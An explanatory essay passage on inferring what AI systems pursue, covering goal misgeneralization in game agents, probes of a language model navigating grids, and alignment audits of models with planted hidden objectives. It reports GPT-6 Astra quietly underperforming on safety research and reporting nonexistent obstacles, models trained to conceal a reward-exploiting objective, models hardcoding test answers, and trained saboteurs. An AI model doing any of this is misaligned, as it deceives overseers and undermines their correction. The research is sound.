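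$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

In words, the lowest value that the AI could expect from $d$ must be higher than the highest value it could expect from $d^*$.

In the example, 40 percent of patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A for half. The AI may therefore expect B to be worth anything from 0.4 to 1, and A anything from 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of patients already had that blood pressure, and each treatment still worked for the same share of them, the ranges would no longer overlap and the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A.

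The observer also has to know what the change is. If the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different, its earlier behavior doesn't rule out any decision. Even an observer who knows the change can never establish from behavior alone that the AI intends to be unfair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the AI expects that it would have turned out equally well for a patient from a different group, and whatever the AI does, its behavior fits some set of beliefs under which it is being fair.

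These limits on the AI's choices assume that it is pursuing the outcome the observer measures. Suppose it has learned its own idea of health instead, and the observer knows only that this agrees with at least 90 percent of the good results. The AI might then expect B to do up to 0.64 worse than A, compared with 0.4 before. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's objective relates to the measured outcome, the AI's past behavior puts no limit on what it might choose for the new patients.

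## The coin and the end of the level: a game-playing network

Engineers know which reward they used to train a program, but they may not know which objective the program has learned to pursue. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

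Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play the game from the screen image. (The 2022 version is titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far end, so getting the coin and reaching the end required the same play in every level.

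### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues then placed the coin at a random reachable spot in each level. The network still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin and picked it up only by accident.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their network got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. That is weak evidence that the network was even partly seeking the coin, because a crude program that picked at random among three ways of moving right, without any input from the screen, got it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the network did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

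In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their network earned almost the same reward as before. This is better evidence than the success rate because it shows directly that seeing the coin made little difference to how the network played. In training, the network had collected the coin largely as a side effect of running right, even though collecting it had looked like the goal.

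Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $R'$ some other reward, and $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ the policies that maximize them. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if, in the training environments $\mathcal{E}$ and the test environments $\mathcal{E}'$,

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

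The agent acts like a maximizer of $R'$ everywhere, but this looks the same as maximizing $R$ only in training. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the test, or quickly learn to. Otherwise, it fails because it lacks the ability. For example, another agent got stuck when they turned its view of its world upside down.

CoinRun rewards only the coin, so the failure doesn't require a badly chosen reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward signal, can also be seen as goal misgeneralization. The goals "do the task" and "make the signal go up" may lead to the same behavior until the system finds a way to change the signal.

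### Putting the coin elsewhere in a few training levels

Koch and colleagues also trained networks with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the levels. With only 2 percent, the network ran to the end without the coin about a third as often as before. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading the coins over the last fifth of every training level. Their network then went for coins anywhere in a level, including places where none had appeared in training.

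A few unusual levels aren't always enough, though, because ignoring them barely lowers the network's average reward. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and is out of place in 2 percent of levels. A network that always runs right and gets 59 percent of those coins by accident loses an average of only $0.02 \times 0.41$, or about 0.008, per level. Training may well stop before it removes such a small loss.

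Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and that the two goals conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level. The theorem doesn't show that networks tend to learn such a policy.

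This happened in the paper's experiments. In one maze game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and networks trained in the ordinary way kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training levels. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and placing it away from the dish in 1 percent of the training levels was enough to keep the networks from going to the dish instead of the cheese.

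Their remedy is to train mostly on levels where the network has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible score. A network that runs past the coin has high regret exactly where the coin is out of place, so these levels appear more often in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward for any mix of levels. The most advanced version of the method performed well in all three of their games, even when the goals conflicted in only one of every 100,000 generated levels.

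That version used the exact best score for each level. A version that estimated the best score from the network's own past play did worse than ordinary training in one game, because the network rarely reached a high score and so its regret looked small. The method also requires someone who can create the unusual levels and reward the right behavior in them. An observer who is still trying to learn what a finished system pursues can't use it this way.

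Armstrong and colleagues tried an algorithm, ACE, that used no rewards from the new levels. It compared images from levels with moved coins to the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. After a person picked the coin reward, the retrained network got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. A network trained to maximize the average of the two rewards, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42 percent. ACE is proprietary, so it is hard to judge whether it would find the right candidates in a more complex game.

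### The wall, the direction, or no goal at all

Moving the coin gives evidence against "get the coin" as the network's objective, but it doesn't show what the objective was instead. It might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level or to move as far right as possible.

The network in CoinRun has two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They peaked when the character was next to the wall.

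Koch and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The character went through the wall and continued right in all 114 cases in which it reached it. If the actor had been trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. With no stops in 114 cases, a stopping rate above about 3 percent is unlikely. The actor's behavior therefore fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", although both came from the same training. Looking inside a system may reveal a different objective from the one that best predicts its actions.

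The wall test has a weakness. The network may have failed to stop at the wall because it never had to learn to, since in training the level ended when the character took the coin there.

The network may also have had no goal. A rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much of the same play. Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to a system only if doing so helps predict its behavior. In the 2022 version of their paper, they test this idea with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, but on artificial paths in a small grid rather than on the CoinRun network. The comparison gave a 0.9999 probability of "agent" for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

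Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a goal. They trained a network in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. Pressing only "up" and "right" would soon get it stuck in a maze, so it must have used the layout to find its way. A complicated set of reactions could produce the same behavior, but "go to the corner" is a much shorter description. A similar test for CoinRun would be a level where the only way to the right begins with a long walk to the left.

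### Keys and chests

In the corner maze, the network headed for the place where the reward had always been. Koch and colleagues also show a network pursuing something that had been a means to the reward. In their keys-and-chests game, the player collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

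The network went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of keys that showed how many it had collected. Koch and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this partly because keys come up more often than rewards and are therefore easier to learn from.

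The rule "collect all the keys first, then open the chests" would explain much of the same behavior. A network following it might be optimizing only for opened chests, having learned an order that never lowered its reward in training. To test whether it also values keys for themselves, an experimenter could make it choose between a spare key and a chest that is about to disappear.

Shah and colleagues give two more examples in which a system keeps using a means after it has stopped being useful. In one game, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step games. It kept collecting many shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which had encountered periods without monsters,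 didn't have this problem.

The other example is Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Shah and colleagues showed it ten dialogues in which working out a sum first required asking for the values of two unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before the answer.

### Objectives relative to a set of tests

The objective that an agent appears to be optimizing is called its behavioral objective. Since the answer depends on the tests, one proposal is to name the tests along with the objective. In an online discussion of the CoinRun work, Edouard Harris suggested choosing a set of environments, recording what the agent does in each, and counting every reward that fits all of the behavior as a candidate. For CoinRun, the candidates would be as follows:

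| Environments in the set | Get the coin | Reach the wall | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Also levels with the coin moved | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Also levels with a permeable wall | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The proposal clarifies what a claim about an objective covers. It also shows that the distinction between lacking an ability and lacking a goal depends on the objective an observer starts with. Harris points out that an agent that does badly at some objective in a new environment may never have been pursuing that objective.

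Different sets of observations can suggest different objectives. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit colored spheres in a certain order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. Someone who watched only this would probably say that the agent wanted to visit the spheres in the right order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward. Someone who saw only this second set might conclude that the agent wanted to get the order wrong. "Follow the partner" fits both sets, but an observer might not think of it without seeing both.

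Adding more environments doesn't guarantee a better answer. Harris later noted that if the set includes every possible environment, the only reward that fits all of an agent's behavior may be a constant one, which explains nothing. The agent might still pursue one objective consistently in some environments and a different one in others. A smaller set avoids this problem, but the result applies only to the environments in that set. To predict behavior in other environments, an observer needs a further assumption, such as that the agent has one simple objective everywhere.

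### Predicting the objective from the training

An agent's training can also help predict which objective it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 trained on one and then a second. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

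To check whether the choices were consistent, the researchers modeled each agent as noisily rational, meaning that it usually chooses the object with the higher score. They fitted one score per object to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.73 percent of the time. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between such objects.

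The agents' preferences also reflected their earlier training. After the second stage, they still tended to favor the first object's shape or color, even when the second object didn't share it. An observer who knew only the most recent reward would miss part of what an agent pursued. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

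Brown and Young used these patterns to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method represents the agent's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. An observer could use such predictions to set reasonable prior odds for objectives that fit the observed behavior equally well. But Brown and Young fitted the method to many similar agents in similar mazes, and even simple tendencies may not carry over to other systems. For example, shape usually mattered more than color in their mazes, but a network that Koch and colleagues trained to find a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

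## A useless key: a language model in a grid

A programmer gives a game-playing network its task through rewards, but a user can give a language model its task in words. The instructions suggest an objective before anyone has seen the model act, though the model may not pursue that objective, or may also pursue another. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by having GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids made of text.

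Each prompt shows the whole grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, the model's position (A) and the goal (G). It also includes the instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasons in writing and then picks one of four moves, and a program updates the grid for the next prompt.

Each grid was 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and had one of six obstacle densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They stopped a run once it had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The model chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 percent in the largest.

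They also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's success or accuracy. A network that had learned to prefer one corner, like the one Koch and colleagues trained in mazes, would have done much worse after a rotation. But every version still marks the goal with a G, so a model that always heads for the letter G would do as well as one that follows the instructions.

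### Keys with and without a door

Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model took the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This behavior fits an objective in which the key is only a means to reach the goal. It also fits an objective that includes collecting keys for their own sake, because the best route passes through the key either way.

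In other grids there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of its moves were optimal, and 75 percent of the rest went toward the key. The 75 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison, because some wrong moves would go toward the key even if the key had no influence on the model. If the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, nearly every wrong move will bring the model closer to the key.

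The most informative grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. Amin and Singh's agent always chooses optimally, so if it valued the key at all, it would take it every time. The language model took the key in 67.3 percent of about 100 runs. If the runs were independent, a model that picked routes at random would take the key at least that often in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. But the language model might have favored that route for some other reason, so the best comparison would be how often it takes the same route with the key removed.

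Arghal and colleagues ran the model on matching grids without a key, and it reached the goal in 75.5 percent of runs, compared with 71.4 percent with the key. They read this as a sign that the key lowers success, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a four-point gap could easily be chance. They also found that the paths with and without a key shared only 66 percent of their squares on average. Some of that difference must come from randomness in how the model picks its words, which would also make two runs without a key differ.

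A weak attraction to keys would explain most of these results. The model's odds of taking the key were about 2 to 1 when doing so added no steps, and about 1 to 5 in the grids without a door, where fetching it usually required a detour.

### Why go to a useless key?

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions don't always override this association. The model may then move toward a key even when the key is useless.

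Alternatively, the model may have misread the task. According to the prompt for the key tests, the model must pick up the key before it can open the door, and should fetch the key first if a door blocks its path. The prompt is the same when the grid has no door. A model that missed the "if" might fetch the key as a means to the goal, mistakenly treating it as necessary.

Or the model may give some value to having keys, as the network in the keys-and-chests game seemed to. The existing runs don't separate these explanations, but a few changes to the grid or the prompt might:

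| Change | If the model misread the task | If it heads for keys out of habit | If it values having a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that there is no door and the key is useless | It ignores the key | It still heads for the key | It still heads for the key |
| The model starts with a key in hand | It ignores the other key | It still heads for the other key | It ignores the other key, unless it wants several |
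| A wall blocks the direct way to the key | It goes around the wall | It moves toward the key and gets stuck | It goes around if the key is worth the steps |

The second change would be easy, because the prompt already has a line on whether the model is carrying a key. Calling the object a pebble instead would show whether the word "key" matters.

These predictions assume a simple habit. A more flexible habit that led the model around walls to any key it could see would be hard to distinguish from valuing keys. An observer might then have to compare how well each description predicts the model's next moves, as with Orseau and colleagues' triangle.

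### What probes found

Researchers can also look inside the model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text). Arghal and colleagues recorded activations just before GPT-OSS-20B began its reasoning and again just before it gave its move. From these activations and the coordinates of a square, their probe predicted whether the square held a wall, open space, the goal or the model itself. They repeated this for every square to produce a map of the grid.

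Before the reasoning, the probe identified roughly 70 percent of squares correctly. Its estimates of the goal's position and the model's position were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, did much worse, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form. After the reasoning, the probe's map was less accurate.

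Information about the next move instead became clearer after the reasoning. A probe for plans predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 percent of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

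Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the grid. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion assumes that the model is wrong about the grid wherever the decoded map is wrong. Overall, 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5 percent were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the model used information the probe missed. A wrong move may also match an inaccurate map by luck, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid.

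### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Even a perfect map wouldn't show that the model uses it to choose its moves. An engineer could estimate how long a cleaning robot has been running from the temperature of its motor, even though the robot doesn't use that temperature to choose its route. To find out whether information affects an action, researchers have to change the information and see whether the action changes.

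Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activations from a run with a different goal or starting position, so that the right move was different too. When they replaced activations in one layer at a time, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it another grid, so this doesn't reveal which information mattered.

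Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked more closely at the step from information to action. They ran the same model 200 times in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. Probes gave them a probability $q(s)$ for each state $s$ that the model might represent itself as being in. They inferred a value $g$ for each state from the model's choices, and defined the belief–action gap of an action $a$ as

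$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes give an 80 percent chance that the model is in a square where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and a 20 percent chance that the values are the other way round. Moving right is then worth 0.8 and moving up 0.2. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

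The average gap fell from 0.47 before the reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the probes' estimates of the model's position had become less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise. But the measure depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29 percent of the model's moves in new states before the reasoning and 45 percent after it. The values are also subject to the ambiguity between planner and reward, since a move that looks inconsistent under one set of values may be sensible under another.

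Asking the model about the grid gives more direct evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it had correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favored as its reasoning progressed. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from an optimal move to a worse one, all six of its answers about the current state were still correct.

Changing the model's written reasoning had a large effect on its choices. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model one prompt followed by part of its reasoning from another, it usually chose the move that matched the reasoning. Adding one sentence in favor of its second choice changed its choice every time, as long as it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Editing the activations had much less effect. One edit produced the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random edit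 of the same size, although a probe could read from the same activations how decided the model was. Okcu and colleagues note that the model may still use this information in a way their edits didn't affect.

The same method could help explain the detours for the useless key. If adding "there is no door, so the key isn't needed" to the model's reasoning stopped them, that would be evidence that the model had misread the task.

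### When a lack of ability looks like a lack of a goal

Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which fog hid everything the model hadn't yet come near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Arghal and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the models had never trained on similar problems, but someone who saw only these paths might conclude that the models weren't trying to reach the goal.

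The goal-directedness score (GD) from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* allows for such limits:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but every reading contains a random error. To test how well the model measures, the researchers first ask it for the height of a single block. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that well and always used the two that seemed tallest.

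Two random blocks make a tower 15 centimeters high on average. If a model's towers average 15.9 centimeters and the simulation shows it could have reached 16.8, its score is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. A second model whose towers also average 15.9 centimeters scores 1 if it measures so badly that it could not have done better. The tower heights alone would not show that only the first model fell short of its ability.

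Most of the eight models tested, all from spring 2025 or earlier, were not fully goal-directed on some tasks. They often took too few measurements, although they measured more carefully when measuring was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

A score below 1 can have causes other than a lack of effort. Building a tower also requires tracking several estimates while planning the next step, and a model may be worse at this than its results on the separate parts suggest. The score depends on the observer having listed every ability the task requires.

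### The same code under two descriptions

An observer can keep a task the same and change only its apparent purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported such a comparison for its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI researchers had noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when they used it for safety research. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 percent when it presented them as capabilities research.

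The code in each pair was technically the same, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation. This rules out that the safety tasks required harder programming, or a kind of programming that Astra is bad at. The safety wording may still have made the code harder to follow, but this is less likely because the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

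An observer would also struggle to detect the problem from ordinary work, because Astra missed about 84 percent of the items even under the capabilities framing. If it misses 90 percent when it holds back, a single missed item favors holding back by a likelihood ratio of only 0.90/0.84, or about 1.07.

Matching the tasks shows that the framing matters but not why. To learn more, OpenAI left out certain runs and measured the gap again:

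| Runs left out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose written reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose written reasoning expresses any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra expressed some doubt but neither refused nor wrote that it would do less. The doubts may have caused the poor work, but the comparison among these runs is no longer matched, so tasks that raise doubts may differ from the others in ways that also affect the score. Astra's written reasoning may also omit a motive, since OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to.

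OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. When developers added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, as expected from an overcautious model. Neel Nanda, quoted by thezvi, objects that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

Astra may also have learned to do less work without saying so because training rewarded it. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automated graders from that training gave higher scores for quietly doing less than for refusing or doing the whole task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the behavior.

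Much safety research looks dangerous out of context because it involves tasks such as training models to evade monitors. A further experiment could vary how dangerous a task looks separately from whether it is safety research. An overcautious model should do worse on anything that looks dangerous, including capabilities research, but work normally on safety tasks that look harmless. A model trying to hinder safety research should do worse on harmless-looking safety tasks too, unless it underperformed only when it could use caution as an excuse.

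## A model with a planted objective: what auditors could find

Nobody knows for certain why GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research, so researchers can't score the competing explanations. They can avoid this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

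The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. Reward models can have biases, such as favoring long answers, and a language model can learn to exploit them. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that reward models have 52 biases, which the researchers had made up. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

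### Three stages of training

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on invented documents describing all 52 biases, then trained it to write responses that exploit them. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

One of the made-up biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses acknowledging that training flaws might affect a model's behavior. A model that pursues high scores therefore has a reason to deny pursuing them. An ordinary model would deny it too, so a denial gives an auditor almost no evidence.

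### Five biases left out

A model that adds chocolate to soup may be optimizing for high scores, or it may just have a habit of adding chocolate. To tell whether the model had learned a general objective or a list of habits, both research groups left five biases out of the second stage, which serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. The model had been trained on text describing these five biases but never trained to show them. A model that had learned only habits would have no reason to show them, while one that had learned to do whatever reward models score highly could infer what to do from the descriptions.

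Sheshadri and colleagues tested the Llama model with 100 prompts for each bias. After training on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses, the model exploited both the biases it had practiced and the five held-out ones more often than before. This is good evidence that it had learned more than a list of habits.

The result depended on the training method, though. When the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate high-scoring responses, it exploited the practiced biases more often and the held-out ones less often. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter missed some examples where the response could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model to avoid that bias. If so, this model's failure on the held-out biases doesn't show that it learned only habits.

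### Which objectives still fit?

A model might also exploit the held-out biases because it has learned to act like the AI systems in the documents. This is a serious possibility, because training on documents alone can change behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaves. When prompted to act as PRISM-4, the models behaved as the documents described.

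Another test used biases that the model had never read about in training. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, say, bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer used bullet points. For comparison, they attributed the same kind of preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points in the original Claude model. It grew only slightly in the Llama model, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

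The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for Claude than for Llama, whose behavior mostly fits "exploit the biases in the documents". But Claude's 11-point difference could also come from a mixture of habits and a weak general objective. An experimenter could learn more by telling the model that reward models no longer give higher scores for chocolate. A model that optimizes for high scores should then leave chocolate out, if it treats the claim as true, while a model with a habit of adding chocolate should keep adding it.

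Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the Llama model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into simpler features. One feature was active both on the training documents and when the model exploited very different biases, such as recommending movies and quoting the populations of countries. This suggests a shared mechanism, but the feature also responds to chemistry terms. As with the probes in the grid study, its presence doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its responses.

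### The auditing game

Four teams of researchers investigated the Claude model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat reports that three of them had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its responses. The first three teams found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Marks says such audits take human teams a few days.

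The successful teams relied heavily on the training data. *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that sparse autoencoders, which showed what concepts were active in the model, helped auditors find the documents about reward-model biases. This sometimes worked where searching the data by meaning had failed, although in other cases the search gave similar results.

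Auditors could also get the model to reveal its objective in text. The model had learned not to reveal it when writing as the assistant, but this did not carry over to writing the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues report that 1.2 percent of such messages from the original model revealed information about the biases. When the model instead continued a description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4 percent of the continuations did. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one reveals something is 70 percent for 100 user messages and 91 percent for 20 continuations. Neither method worked on the Llama model after its final stage of training.

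### Was behavior not enough?

With only four teams, the game is weak evidence that auditors need more than a model's behavior, though it is often taken to show this. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

The successful teams had the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed. A document that describes the biases is excellent evidence if it exists, but a model may acquire an objective without any document describing it.

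*Split Personality Training* (2026) seems to go too far in arguing that outside reviewers can't detect these biases from outputs alone because the biases are artificial. Someone who reads enough recipes can notice the chocolate, but is unlikely to guess that it is there to please a reward model. Once an auditor has that idea, they can run the test with news articles through conversation alone. The fourth team may therefore have struggled mainly to think of the right objective, rather than to test it.

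Experiments like Amin and Singh's could in principle identify a goal from behavior alone. But they rely on assumptions, such as perfect optimization, that Arghal and colleagues think are unlikely to hold for language models.

### AI auditors

AI auditors can play the same game many times, starting afresh each time, whereas a human team knows the answer after its first attempt. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave an AI agent the Claude model from the original game, along with tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and inspecting its activations. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and data search were key to success, as they had been for the human teams.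 But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

AuditBench repeats the exercise with 56 models and 14 planted behaviors, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It makes ten guesses per attempt and succeeds if any is right.

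| What the agent can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many generated openings for the model's own response | 51.6% |
| Chat, and changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work through the model's outputs. Tools that read or change activations helped with some models, but never as much as the best of those three. Trying to make the models more honest hurt the audits because the models often reported problems they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

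These results are evidence against the idea that auditors must look inside a model, but the task is easier than in the original game. Most of the planted behaviors are things a model does, such as flattering the user, and an agent can get full marks for naming the behavior without explaining it. None of the tools gave access to the training data, so AuditBench doesn't test the approach that worked in the original game.

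The agents again had the most trouble finding the right hypothesis. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Behavior was enough to identify saboteurs in a game where the auditor knew what to look for. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but didn't train them to hide it. A human auditor read transcripts from an automated agent and correctly distinguished these models from two harmless ones within two hours. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly one time in 32. The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only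 one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other transcripts obscured the worst ones.

### When it helps to look inside

To measure what access to a model's internals adds, an experimenter has to control how much an auditor could learn by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. One rule might be to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others.

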